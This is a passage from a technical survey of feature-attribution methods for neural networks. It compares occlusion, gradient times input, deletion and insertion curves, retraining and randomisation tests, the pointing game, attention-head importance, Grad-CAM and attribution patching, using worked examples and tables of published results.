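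They also report that the problem gets worse as the mask covers more of the input, so it should affect single deletions least and keep-only effects most. LIME, a popular method that fits a linear function to the scores of randomly masked images, is also vulnerable because it masks many regions at once. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight different mask colours. For the ResNet, the regions LIME ranked highest under different colours agreed barely more than randomly chosen regions would.

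Average test scores can hide such disagreements. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) compares twelve baselines for a variant of integrated gradients. On a test that deletes the highest-ranked pixels, the five constant colours scored between 0.3254 and 0.3276 with a ResNet-101, and between 0.5368 and 0.5381 with a transformer. The maps were therefore about equally good on average, but they may still have highlighted different pixels. Scrambled and noisy baselines changed the scores more, but how they did so depended on the network.

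Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested whether common replacements remove information. They measured how much each replacement lowers the network's scores and how unfamiliar the resulting images are to the network. Replacements that removed more information also produced more unfamiliar images, and this trade-off held for inpainting too. For most replacements, the network still confidently predicted some class when given an image made only of the replacement, which suggests that these baselines aren't neutral.

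They suggest generating an image that sets every activation in the network's next-to-last layer to zero, and they report that this improves the trade-off. Generating this image requires access to the network's internals and a new optimisation for each network.

### What the remedies cost

Realistic replacement answers the objection most directly, since a good inpainting model produces pictures that could have been in the training set. But it may restore what was deleted. If only a dog's head is missing, the model will probably draw a dog's head. Popescu and colleagues describe this as exchanging false positives, where a region gets credit because a crude replacement itself changes the network's output, for false negatives, where a region gets no credit because the inpainting model can guess it from the rest of the picture.

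Their own proposal uses knockoffs, which are statistical replacements for variables that fit the data but resemble the originals as little as possible. They trained a generative network to make the knockoffs for 500 epochs on MNIST, whose 28-by-28-pixel digits are among the easiest images to generate. The larger of two versions of the network overfitted and gave a worse balance between realism and independence from the originals.

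Training a network on masked images makes them familiar to it, so nothing has to be drawn in place of the deleted part. Training a ResNet-50 this way took Jain and colleagues about 20 hours on four graphics processors. A more serious problem is that retraining produces a different network, whose attributions may not hold for the one in use. Developers can avoid this problem by training with masks from the start and deploying that network, but a user who reaches a model only through a company's interface can't train or deploy it.

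Leaving out tokens needs no retraining and no baseline, but it works only for transformers. A token is either in the list or not, with no intermediate state at which to take a derivative. Jain and colleagues therefore could not combine this method with learned masks, and it has no counterpart in gradient times input.

Sridhar and colleagues propose the remedy that takes the least computation, which is to correct only the scores. Their method replaces the list of scores $z$ with $Wz + t$, and fits $W$ and $t$ so that the corrected answer for a masked input matches the original answer for the intact one. With two classes, $W$ and $t$ contain six numbers in total. They tested the method on medical images, exam questions and tables, and report that it works about as well as retraining, and sometimes better.

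Their target is questionable, though. They measure the bias by how much the mix of predicted classes shifts under masking, but some shift is correct. Suppose 30% of scans show a tumour and a mask hides everything. The best guess for every scan is then "healthy", so even an ideal classifier's predictions would go from 70% to 100% healthy, and the measure would count this as bias. Matching the original answers also penalises the classifier for changing its prediction when the tumour is hidden. The six-number correction has no access to which patch is missing, so it can't do much harm of this kind, but it can also only undo a general tilt towards one class.

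### Whether gradient times input escapes the objection

Gradient times input runs the network once, on the intact image. It can't mistake a photograph for a crossword puzzle, because it never puts black squares in one. A small example shows why this could be an advantage:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2 - 5\max(0,\; |x_1 - x_2| - 1)$$

Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are neighbouring pixels that rarely differ by more than 1 in real images. The last term then responds to sharp contrast and has no effect on ordinary input. At (2, 2) the score is 4. Setting $x_1$ to zero gives $2 - 5 = -3$, a drop of 7, 5 of which comes from the artificial edge. Gradient times input gives each pixel 2, which is what each contributes on realistic images. These attributions sum to 4, which matches the drop from deleting both pixels because that creates no edge between them.

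Gradient times input can be the better attribution because it is a bad estimate of the deletion effect, but then we can't use the measured deletion effect to justify it. An estimate of what happens when a black square covers the pixel should include the network's response to the square. If we instead defend gradient times input as a measure of the pixel's contribution without such side effects, we have to explain why the slope at one point should reveal that contribution. In a saturated network it doesn't, so a large gap between the masking map and the gradient times input map could come from either saturation or the response to the square.

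The slopes have a related weakness. A derivative with respect to one pixel describes changing that pixel while its neighbours stay fixed, which also seldom happens in real photographs. Training constrains the scores of realistic images much more firmly than the slopes in such directions, and the manipulated photographs of Dombrowski and colleagues show how easily those slopes can change. The factor $x - b$ also still depends on the baseline, so the black cat gets no attribution here either. Gradient times input avoids only the reaction to a visible mask.

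### Deleting words

A word can simply be removed from a sentence, which Jain and colleagues mention as an advantage of text over images. But removing a word moves all later words forward by one position, and the remaining sentence may be ungrammatical or mean something else. For example, removing "not" from "The film was not bad" leaves an ordinary sentence with the opposite verdict. As with image tokens, there is also no intermediate input between the sentence with the word and the sentence without it, so there is no derivative.

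Gradient times input needs a replacement vector, usually the zero vector, which Ancona and colleagues used for film reviews. Zero corresponds to some colour in an image, but it generally has no meaning in a space of word vectors, because the position of the origin is a by-product of training. As with the digits, adding the same vector to every word vector and correcting the biases in the next layer would leave the model's behaviour unchanged but alter a map with a zero baseline. Using an actual token's vector as the baseline makes the comparison explicit, but someone still has to pick the token.

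Recent work hasn't settled on a single replacement. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which attributes the reasoning of models that answer questions about images, replaces words of the question with the padding token, normally used to fill out short inputs. *DMDIntel* (2026) uses whitespace characters. Sridhar and colleagues insert the string UNKWORDS. A padding token in mid-sentence or a made-up word is probably as unusual an input for a language model as a grey square is for an image network. Interpreto's *Occlusion*, the documentation of a current software library, describes masking, deleting and replacing words as variants of one method, though each can give a different attribution.

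*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) instead leaves the word in place but prevents the rest of the text from attending to it. This keeps the other words in their positions and needs no replacement. The earlier attention example shows how much the choice can matter. In it, two words have the numbers 2 and 1, which serve as both matching scores and values, and their weighted average is 1.731.

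| Deletion effect | First word | Second word |
|---|---|---|
| Set the word's number to zero | 1.000 | −0.031 |
| Block attention to the word | 0.731 | −0.269 |

Setting the second word's number to zero hardly changes the output, because the word stays in the average with a weight of 0.119. Blocking the word removes it from the average, and its attribution becomes almost nine times as large.

Unlike striking out a word, blocking can be gradual. If a mask value multiplies the word's share before the weights are normalised, the derivative at $m = 1$ is the word's weight times the difference between its value and the current average:

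$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial m_j} = a_j\,(v_j - o)$$

where $a_j$ is the weight, $v_j$ the value and $o$ the average. This resembles gradient times input, with the average of all the words as the baseline and the attention weight as the slope. In the example it gives 0.197 and −0.197. It gets both signs right, but it estimates only about a quarter of the first word's effect, because blocking that word completely hands all of its weight to the other.

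## How well the approximation does in experiments

The attention example is small enough to check by hand, but for a trained network, the only way to find the error of gradient times input is to delete parts of many inputs and compare the measured effects with the estimates. This tests the approximation, but it can't show whether the network relied on the parts with large effects. Measured deletion effects miss redundant evidence and include the network's response to the mask. Finding out what a network relies on takes other tests, which have weaknesses too.

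### Correlations with measured deletions

Ancona and colleagues tested gradient times input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation by deleting random sets of inputs as well as single inputs. They correlated the summed attributions of the deleted inputs with the changes in the output, for sets ranging from one input to about 80% of all inputs. The classifiers were fully connected and convolutional networks for MNIST digits, with four different nonlinearities; a simple convolutional network for the small photographs of CIFAR-10; the much larger Inception V3 for ImageNet photographs; and two networks for IMDB film reviews.

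When each set contains one input, the correlation directly compares gradient times input with the deletion effect it estimates. The paper shows the correlations only as curves, so the findings are limited to which curves are close together.

In a fully connected digit network with hyperbolic tangent units, gradient times input behaved more like single deletion than the other gradient-based methods did. Ancona and colleagues infer that the slope at the input was close to the average slope between the input and zero. This is plausible because changing one pixel only slightly changes the sum entering each unit, so the slope of a smooth unit hardly changes. It also fits Deng and colleagues' finding that their Taylor formula matched single-pixel occlusion almost exactly in a fully connected network with smooth units.

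Inception V3 was much harder. All the gradient-based methods predicted the sign of an attribution poorly, and their maps looked noisy. A wrong sign may matter little for a single pixel of a photograph, because each pixel has a tiny effect. It matters more when someone adds up the estimates over a region, since the errors cancel only if they are unrelated from pixel to pixel.

All the methods gave equivalent results on the very shallow classifier of film reviews, where the effects of single deletions add up almost perfectly. The approximation works there because the classifier is nearly linear, so this result is little evidence of how well it works on other networks.

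A high correlation can also hide large errors in the amounts. Take the score

$$f(x) = x_1^2 + x_2^2 + \dots + x_d^2$$

with a baseline of zero. Gradient times input is $2x_i^2$ for each input, exactly twice the deletion effect, and the same holds for every set of inputs. The correlation is therefore a perfect 1, although every estimate is 100% too high. Adding the same number to every attribution wouldn't change the correlation either, because each correlation uses sets of a single size. The test shows whether a method gets the relative effects right, and anyone who needs the actual drop in the score has to measure the error in the score's own units.

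### Image regions in vision-language models

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent comparison on four models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, that take an image and a question and write out their reasoning before answering. Kang, Han and colleagues divided each image into regions, typically 16 to 128, by grouping image tokens with similar features, so each region roughly covers an object or a block of text.

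To delete a region, they blocked attention to its tokens in every layer. They then fed the model its original output instead of having it generate a new one, a technique called teacher forcing, and recorded how much the log-probability of each token fell. The main result is the rank correlation between each method's scores for the regions and the measured effects of deleting them. The correlation is 1 if both put the regions in the same order. They also measured the drop in log-probability from deleting the five highest-scoring regions. The table gives the range over the four models, with each model's results averaged over five kinds of task.

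| | Rank correlation | Drop from deleting the top five | Seconds per ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.29–0.31 | 0.10–0.15 | 0.01 |
| Average attention | 0.40–0.41 | 0.29–0.35 | 0.02 |
| Pixel gradient | 0.62–0.64 | 0.76–0.84 | 2.5–3.1 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.69–0.71 | 0.84–0.91 | 2.3–2.8 |
| Trained estimator | 0.70–0.72 | 0.98–1.02 | 0.02–0.03 |

The pixel gradient clearly carries information about which regions matter, but the correlation of 0.64 does not measure the error of gradient times input, because Kang and colleagues describe the method they tested as the derivative of the output with respect to the pixels, which is a gradient map. Blocking attention also differs from replacing pixels with a baseline, so even exact pixel-deletion effects might not reach a correlation of 1. The version of layer-wise relevance propagation in the table, which is adapted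 to attention, is more closely related to gradient times input and did somewhat better.

The scale is also odd, because random scores should have a rank correlation near zero, not 0.3. Region size may explain this. If each region's score is the sum of random pixel scores, larger regions get higher scores. Deleting a larger region also usually has a larger effect, so part of every correlation in the table could come from size alone.

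The timings do not include measured deletion, but Kang and colleagues give the number of runs it needs. With 50 regions, it takes 50 masked runs and one intact run. A gradient takes about as much computation as two or three ordinary runs, so it reduces the computation by a factor of roughly 20. The reduction is far larger for an occlusion map, which has thousands of windows.

Gradient times input saves computation when the input has many parts and there are few outputs to explain, but the saving can disappear when there are many outputs. Under teacher forcing, one masked run gives a region's effect on every token of the text, so 50 masked runs are enough to measure the effects of 50 regions on all the reasoning steps. One backward pass estimates the effects of all regions, but on only one output. Separate maps for 100 reasoning steps therefore take 100 backward passes, which is more computation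 than the 50 masked runs.

The trained estimator in the last row is a linear function of the model's attention weights. Kang and colleagues fitted it to measured deletion effects from 2,000 examples with 32 random masks each, which took about four and a half hours on one graphics processor. Once fitted, it needs neither masked runs nor gradients. For Qwen3-VL, one of the models tested, estimators trained on only one kind of task had average correlations of 0.60 to 0.63 across all five kinds, slightly below the pixel gradient's 0.64. An estimator trained on mathematical diagrams scored 0.54 on documents, compared with 0.65 for the gradient. The estimator's advantage over the gradient came from training on a mixture of all five kinds.

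### Leaving out words of a prompt

For language models, the counterpart of occlusion is to leave out one word of the prompt at a time. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) defines a word's influence on a whole response in this way. Let $L(C)$ be the average log-probability per token of the original response when the model has the prompt $C$. For a prompt $X$ and its $k$-th word, the influence is

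$$\Delta_k = \left| L(X \text{ without word } k) - L(X) \right|$$

Masking each word of a 300-word prompt in turn takes 301 runs, including one on the unmasked prompt, again under teacher forcing. One backward pass from $L(X)$ would give gradient times input for all 300 words.

Averaging over tokens strongly affects which words count as influential. Suppose the response has 200 tokens. Removing one word lowers the log-probability of the token that states the final answer by 4 and changes nothing else, so the word's influence is 4/200 = 0.02. Removing another word lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.03, so that word's influence is 0.03. The second word ranks higher, although the first may have determined the answer. A word can also have an influence of zero if it raises the log-probability of one token and lowers that of another by the same amount, because the two changes cancel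 before the absolute value is taken.

Taking the absolute value treats words that support the response the same as words that count against it. That makes sense for finding words the response depends on in either direction, but in a test of gradient times input it would hide sign errors, which were the main problem in Inception V3. A fair comparison also has to sum the products over all the numbers in a word's vector before taking the absolute value, as for the three colours of a pixel.

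### Insertion and deletion curves

Many studies judge attribution maps by deleting parts of the input in order of attribution. A deletion curve plots the class probability as pixels are removed, highest-ranked first. If the map ranks the pixels well, the probability should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the curve. An insertion curve starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a large area is better. The two curves extend the deletion effect and the keep-only effect from single regions to a growing set of pixels.

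Ancona and colleagues used a deletion curve to compare two maps of a handwritten zero, one from integrated gradients and one from single deletions. Only integrated gradients highlighted the empty centre. Removing pixels in the order given by single deletions changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the order given by integrated gradients had the larger effect. They attribute this to the pixels in the centre, which matter little individually but a lot together. The result of the comparison therefore depends on how many pixels the test removes.

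Even exact deletion effects can do badly on these curves. Consider

$$f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = \max(0.6\,x_3,\; x_1x_2)$$

with all inputs at 1 and a baseline of zero. The score is 1. Deleting $x_1$ or $x_2$ lowers it to 0.6, and deleting $x_3$ has no effect, so the deletion effects are 0.4, 0.4 and 0. Gradient times input gives 1, 1 and 0, which is the same order. The table compares this order with two others, using the average score after one, two and three steps as the area under each curve.

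| Order | Scores during insertion | Area | Scores during deletion | Area | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 0, 1, 1 | 0.67 | 0.6, 0.6, 0 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| $x_3, x_1, x_2$ | 0.6, 0.6, 1 | 0.73 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| $x_1, x_3, x_2$ | 0, 0.6, 1 | 0.53 | 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

The order given by the true deletion effects has the worst difference of the three. The best order starts with $x_3$ because $x_3$ alone is enough for a score of 0.6, even though deleting $x_3$ changes nothing. The curves test how well a ranking works for sets of every size, whereas a deletion effect measures the change from removing one part. The curves also use only the order of the attributions, so an estimate that is ten times too large for every pixel gets the same result as an exact one.

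### Training a method to do well on the test

If a good attribution map is one with good curves, the curves can be optimised directly. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) does this by training a second network to produce maps for the classifier. Each training step picks a random number $k$, keeps only the $k$ highest-ranked pixels of a picture, and adjusts the second network so that the classifier's probability for its original answer stays high. Because every $k$ is equally likely, this amounts to raising the average height of the insertion curve.

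Møller and colleagues trained the method, Ra-NEM, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested it on 1,000 others with three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. They did not compare it with gradient times input or part-by-part occlusion. The closest methods they included were the gradient map, integrated gradients and RISE, which covers many random parts of the image at once and averages the masks, weighting each by the network's output. The first column of results is the insertion area minus the deletion area. The second measures how much the map changes when the input changes slightly, so lower is better.

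| | Insertion minus deletion | Sensitivity to small input changes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.294 | 1.332 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.374 | 1.298 |
| RISE | 0.422 | 0.362 |
| Ra-NEM | 0.494 | 0.152 |

Ra-NEM took half as long as the gradient map, and RISE took about 1,600 times as long. The order in the first column is roughly what one would expect from how each method works. The gradient map never deletes anything, integrated gradients fades the whole image, RISE deletes random parts, and Ra-NEM trains on the test itself.

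A deletion test is the right test for a map meant to predict what happens when pixels disappear, and a method that uses deletions deserves its advantage there. But the test is circular if it is used to show that the method finds what the network relies on, because the method and the test both measure the response to deletion. Suppose a network answers "crossword puzzle" when black squares cover certain parts of a picture. A method that masks with black squares will rank those parts highly, and a test that uses black squares will confirm the ranking, although the network may not use those parts in the intact picture. Gradient times input would score worse on this test because it leaves out the response to the mask.

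Using a different replacement in the test than in the method reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Møller and colleagues calculated both curves with three replacements for ConvNeXt, one of the convolutional networks.

| Insertion minus deletion | Noise | Zero | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 |
| RISE | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 |
| Ra-NEM | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 |

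The methods rank in the same order with all three replacements. But Ra-NEM's lead over RISE falls from 0.199 with zeros to 0.063 with blur, so the size of an advantage is hard to interpret without knowing which replacement was used. Ra-NEM was also trained with all three replacements, so none of these results tests it on a new one.

Training for the test didn't give Ra-NEM the best result on every network. On VGG16, an older convolutional network, it came fifth, 0.139 behind RISE. Møller and colleagues suggest this is because Ra-NEM predicts each map in one pass and can't correct the map by trying masks on the image being explained.

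Their proof that the best ranking also gives the best set of pixels of every size relies on the assumption that the best set of $n$ pixels lies inside the best set of $n+1$. They concede that this is arguably unrealistic for many models, and it fails in the three-input example, where the best single input is $x_3$ but the best pair is $x_1$ and $x_2$. Fong and colleagues found that larger masks scored at least as high in 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, for masks up to the extremal size. This supports a weaker claim than the assumption, because a larger mask can raise the score without containing the smaller one.

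The definition of the deletion curve also needs checking in each paper. Møller and colleagues describe removing the most relevant pixels first, but their formula keeps those pixels and removes the least relevant ones. If both curves replace removed pixels in the same way, this formula gives the insertion curve in reverse, so it adds no information. Removing the most relevant pixels first produces different images and can lead to a different conclusion, as in the three-input example.

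### Retraining after removal

Images with many missing pixels are unlike the training data, so the classifier's output may fall because the images are unfamiliar. In 2018, Hooker and colleagues proposed computing an attribution map for every image, replacing the highest-ranked pixels, training a new classifier on the altered images and measuring its accuracy. If accuracy falls a lot, the removed pixels contained information about the class that the remaining pixels could not supply. Unfamiliar images no longer explain the fall, because the new classifier was trained on images altered in the same way.

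However, the result describes a new network trained without the removed inputs, not the original classifier. Suppose two inputs always have the same value, and the original classifier uses only the first. Both gradient times input and occlusion correctly give all the credit to that input. When it is removed, the new network learns to use the second input and loses no accuracy, so the attributions look wrong even though they are correct. The test measures whether the remaining inputs can replace the removed information, which doesn't show whether the original classifier relied on it.

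The shape of the removed area can also reveal the answer. If a map marks exactly the stroke of a handwritten 3 and the test replaces the stroke with grey, the result is a grey 3 on a black background, which the new network can still recognize. Accuracy stays high even though the map was right, and a scattered map that destroys the shape could score better.

### Randomising the weights

Another test replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers and computes the map again. If the map stays the same, it can't be describing what the network learned. Researchers usually randomise one layer after another, starting at the output. *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) shows this test on VGG16 for gradient times activation, which is the same product computed for values inside the network. In its example of an Irish terrier, the map looks random once the randomisation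 reaches the later convolutional layers.

This test checks for gross faults and can expose methods that alter the backward pass so much that the result mostly traces the edges in the picture. Occlusion and gradient times input use the actual outputs and derivatives of the network they are given, so they describe the randomised network as correctly as the trained one. Passing the test is little evidence that one is better than the other, or that either is a good attribution.

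Comparing maps without their signs can also be misleading. Take a digit whose stroke covers 20% of the image, with pixel values of 1 in the stroke and 0 elsewhere. With a baseline of zero, gradient times input is zero outside the stroke for any network. If the slopes before and after randomisation are independent draws from a normal distribution, the two signed maps have an expected correlation of zero, but their absolute values have a correlation of about 0.58, only because both maps are zero in the same places. Occlusion with one-pixel black squares also gives zero in those places.

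Rebuffi and colleagues use a related check that doesn't change the weights. For 1,000 ImageNet images, they compared the maps for the most likely and least likely classes. Guided backpropagation, which changes the rule for ReLUs in the backward pass, gave nearly the same map for both, so its maps can't explain why the network chose one class over the other. For gradient times activation, the two maps were negatively correlated. They conclude that the network has learned opposite relationships for the two classes, but softmax may also contribute. Their formulas use the gradient of the training loss, which depends on the log-probability, and evidence for the most likely class lowers the log-probability of every other class.

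### Pointing at the labelled object

The pointing game uses pictures in which people have marked the objects. A method produces a map for each class in the picture and scores a hit if the map's highest point falls on an object of that class. Rebuffi and colleagues allow an error of 15 pixels. The table gives the percentage of hits on the 4,952 test pictures of PASCAL VOC 2007. The second number in each cell is for difficult pictures, where the object covers less than a quarter of the picture and another class is present. The rows for the image centre, the gradient at the pixels and RISE come from Fong and colleagues, and the others from Rebuffi and colleagues. Both groups used the same software, and their results for another method, Grad-CAM, agree to within 0.1 points.

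| All / difficult pictures | VGG16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.6 / 42.4 | 69.6 / 42.4 |
| Gradient at the pixels | 76.3 / 56.9 | 72.3 / 56.8 |
| Gradient at the best layer | 86.6 / 66.4 | 83.9 / 70.3 |
| Gradient times activation, best layer | 86.4 / 74.5 | 90.2 / 81.9 |
| Gradient times activation, layers combined | 86.9 / 77.4 | 91.2 / 83.8 |
| RISE | 86.9 / 75.1 | 86.4 / 78.8 |

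Always pointing at the centre gets 69.6% without using a network, so the gradient map of ResNet-50 adds less than three points on the full set. The difficult pictures are more informative because that baseline does much worse on them. There, multiplying by the activation raises the score at the best layer from 66.4% to 74.5% for VGG16 and from 70.3% to 81.9% for ResNet-50. The resulting maps do about as well as RISE or better, and they need only one backward pass.

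These results don't carry over directly to gradient times input at the pixels, because the best layers for gradient times activation were near the end of both networks, where each position stands for a large block of the image. Combining the layers helped only with suitable weights. Weighting each layer by how well a simple linear classifier could predict the class from it raised the score on difficult pictures by 1.8 points for ResNet-50 and 2.9 for VGG16. Weighting by the spread of the activations lowered the score for VGG16 by about 7 points. The table also shows the layer and the combination that scored best in this same game, so the results are somewhat optimistic.

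A hit shows only that the highest point of the map lies on the object, whatever the rest of the map looks like. A more serious problem is that the marked area shows where the object is, which may not be what the network used. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a correct map is highest on the water and counts as a miss. A map that is highest on the boat would count as a hit, even though it hides the network's reliance on water, which is the problem a user would most want to find.

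The same objection applies to any comparison with people, whether they draw outlines, choose the more convincing map or have their eye movements recorded. Such data show what people find relevant, so agreement with them is evidence of what the network uses only if we already know that the network uses the same things. Ancona and colleagues also warn that human judges favour explanations close to their own expectations over ones that may describe the network better. Agreement with people can still be valuable for other reasons, such as when a doctor has to read the map quickly.

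### Tasks where the relevant part is known

The best way around this is to build a task in which only one part of the input can reveal the class. For example, one could add a small mark to random photographs and let its colour determine the label. If nothing else in the photographs is related to the label, a network that classifies new pictures perfectly must use the mark. One can then judge a map by whether it highlights the mark, regardless of whether it looks sensible. Rebuffi and colleagues list two such efforts from 2019, a benchmark of relative feature importance and a data set for measuring the accuracy of visual explanations. The simulated data with suppressor variables and the artificial images of Gjølbye and colleagues, both discussed earlier, take the same approach.

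A more natural variant pastes objects onto background scenes and trains two networks on the same pictures, one to classify the object and the other to classify the scene. Attributions on the object should be larger for the first network. This comparison doesn't require either network to ignore the other part of the picture completely. It also cancels some effects of the picture itself, such as a bright object getting large attributions merely because its values are far from the baseline.

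Even when we know where the information is, some cases remain open. If the network uses the background to correct the colour of the mark for the lighting, the background is a suppressor variable. An occlusion map that highlights the background then correctly shows the effect of deleting it, but the test counts this as an error. Another difficulty arises when one class has a mark and the other has none, because the evidence for the second class is then an empty spot. Both measures miss this evidence unless the baseline contains the mark, just as they miss the black cat when the baseline is black.

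## The same approximation for units inside a network

A mask can also sit on a unit inside the network, and researchers used it there long before attribution maps of photographs. In 1989, Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, wanted to know which units a trained network could do without. They defined the relevance of unit $i$ as the training error without the unit minus the error with it:

$$\rho_i = E_{\text{without } i} - E_{\text{with } i}$$

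This is a deletion effect measured on the error, so a useful unit has a positive relevance. Measuring it takes a pass through the whole training set for every unit. Mozer and Smolensky therefore imagined a gate that multiplies the unit's output by a mask value $\alpha_i$, and estimated the relevance as $-\partial E/\partial \alpha_i$ at $\alpha_i = 1$. The network doesn't need actual gates, because their values always stay at 1.

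In one test, a network had four inputs whose correlations with the correct answer were 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, so the first input alone was enough. The network's weights still followed the correlations (3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01), while the estimated relevance was 0.46 for the first input and close to zero for the rest. The estimate picked out the right input but was much too low, as that input's measured relevance was 5.36, almost twelve times as large. Part of the gap may come from the output unit, a sigmoid that is nearly flat once training has brought it close to its target.

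Mozer and Smolensky also found that the choice of error function can make the estimate rank units incorrectly. They trained a network on a rule that covers 15 of 16 cases and an exception that covers one. With absolute errors, the estimated relevance was 1.49 for the unit that handled the rule and 0.17 for the unit that handled the exception. With squared errors, the estimates were 0.029 and 0.033, which reversed the order. The slope of a squared error approaches zero as the output approaches its target, so the 15 cases that the network had learned best contributed almost nothing to the estimate.

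### The derivation for a hidden unit

Let $a$ be a unit's activation, $b$ its baseline, and $F(a)$ the score as a function of that activation, with everything else in the network computed as usual. The derivation for inputs carries over directly:

$$\left.\frac{\partial}{\partial m} F\big(b + m(a-b)\big)\right|_{m=1} = (a - b)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a}$$

Backpropagation computes $\partial F/\partial a$ for every unit on its way to the input, so one backward pass gives the estimates for all layers. A channel or an attention head outputs many numbers, so its estimate is the sum of each number times its gradient, just as a pixel's estimate is the sum over its three colour values.

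In the earlier network, $f = 2h_1 - h_2$, the hidden units have activations of 2 and 1 at the input (2, 1). With a baseline of zero, the formula gives 4 and −1. Both are exact, because the score is linear in the hidden units. For the input $x_1$, the estimate was 2 but the deletion effect was 3. The error depends on the non-linearities between the gate and the score, and a unit close to the output has fewer of them after it.

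### Attention heads

Each attention layer of a transformer contains several heads, which compute separate weighted averages in parallel. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, put a gate $\xi_h$ on each head and defined its importance as the average size of the gate derivative:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}_x\left|A_h(x)^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial A_h(x)}\right|$$

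Here $A_h$ is the head's output and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. They took the absolute value before averaging so that examples with opposite signs wouldn't cancel.

*Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* removed attention heads one at a time from a translation model. Only 8 of the 96 heads in the encoder's self-attention changed translation quality significantly when removed, and 4 of those 8 removals improved it. Most attention layers still worked with a single head. But in the last layer that connects the encoder to the decoder, keeping only the best head lowered the quality score by more than 13.5 points, from 36.05. As with pixels, removing several heads together can have a large effect even when removing each one alone has a small effect.

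When Michel and colleagues removed heads in order of estimated importance, $I_h$, they could remove 20% of the heads from the translation model and 40% from BERT, a language model, without a noticeable drop in quality. Ordering the heads by the measured effect of removing each one alone gave worse results. That measured effect is the change in overall quality, in which gains on some sentences offset losses on others. A head that helps half the sentences and hurts the other half can therefore have a measured effect of zero and a high $I_h$. The experiment is a good argument for using $I_h$ to prune, but it isn't evidence that the gate derivative accurately predicts the effect of deleting a head.

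The formula is still in use. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) applied it to a model with 66 billion parameters. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) points out that a head that focuses on a few words and a head that spreads its attention widely can get similar scores if their outputs are comparable. A deletion estimate should behave this way, because the rest of the network receives only the head's output.

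### Maps from intermediate layers

A convolutional layer outputs a stack of channels, each of which is a small grid of activations. Let $x_{ku}$ be the activation of channel $k$ at position $u$, and $g_{ku}$ the derivative of the score with respect to it. The sum of the products $g_{ku}x_{ku}$ over all positions estimates the effect of deleting channel $k$. The sum over all channels at position $u$ estimates the effect of deleting that position, and the sums for all positions form a map of the image. This is the gradient-times-activation map that did well in the pointing game.

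Rebuffi and colleagues call it the linear approximation and derive it by imagining a layer that multiplies every channel by 1. The derivative with respect to each multiplier is a sum over positions, and the map shows how much each position contributes to these sums.

Grad-CAM, a popular method for image networks, uses the same ingredients but averages the gradient of each channel over all positions first:

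$$\max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \bar g_k\, x_{ku}\Big)$$

In ResNet-50, the last convolutional layer feeds into an average over positions and then a linear layer. The gradient is therefore the same at every position, so Grad-CAM's averaging of the gradient over positions changes nothing, and Grad-CAM is the positive part of the linear approximation. The score is also linear in these activations, so the linear approximation gives the exact effect of setting the activations at a position to zero. In the pointing game with ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored 90.3% at its best layer, almost the same as the linear approximation at its best layer.

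Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradients over all positions, which loses information in earlier layers. Suppose a channel has an activation of 1 at both a cat and a dog, and its gradient for the class "cat" is 1 at the cat and −1 at the dog. The linear approximation gives 1 at the cat and −1 at the dog, but Grad-CAM gives 0 at both because the gradients average to zero. Rebuffi and colleagues found that Grad-CAM worked only at the last convolutional layer, and that at most layers of ResNet-50 it did worse than always pointing at the centre of the image.

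### Activations from a second input

Zero is as questionable a baseline for a hidden unit as for a word vector. Activation patching instead replaces the unit's activation with its value on another input. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) give a language model the prompt "City: Barcelona, Country:", to which the answer is Spain, and a second prompt with Beijing in place of Barcelona. They record the activations on both prompts, then rerun the model on the Barcelona prompt with one unit's activation replaced by its value from the Beijing prompt, and measure how the log-probability of "Spain" changes. A large change shows that the unit carries information the answer depends on.

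Attribution patching, a name that the researcher Neel Nanda introduced, estimates this change from the gradient. If $a$ is the unit's activation on the first input, $a'$ its activation on the second, and $F$ the measured output, then

$$F(a') - F(a) \;\approx\; (a' - a)\cdot\frac{\partial F}{\partial a}$$

This is gradient times input with $a'$ as the baseline and the sign reversed, because it estimates a change instead of a drop.

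For a small example, keep the two hidden units and add a ReLU at the output:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad f = \max(0,\, 2h_1 - h_2)$$

The first input is (2, 1), with a score of 3. The second is (1, 0), with a score of 0.

| | $h_1$ | $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Activation on the first input | 2 | 1 |
| Activation on the second input | 0 | 1 |
| Slope of the score on the first input | 2 | −1 |
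| Estimated change | −4 | 0 |
| Measured change | −3 | 0 |

Replacing $h_1$ with 0 would take $2h_1 - h_2$ from 3 to −1, but the output can't go below zero, so the score falls by 3, not the estimated 4. Both methods give $h_2$ no effect because its value is the same on both inputs, although setting it to zero would raise the score to 4. Patching shows only which units account for the difference between the two inputs. With Barcelona and Beijing, it can find units that detect which city is named, but not units that detect that the question is about countries.

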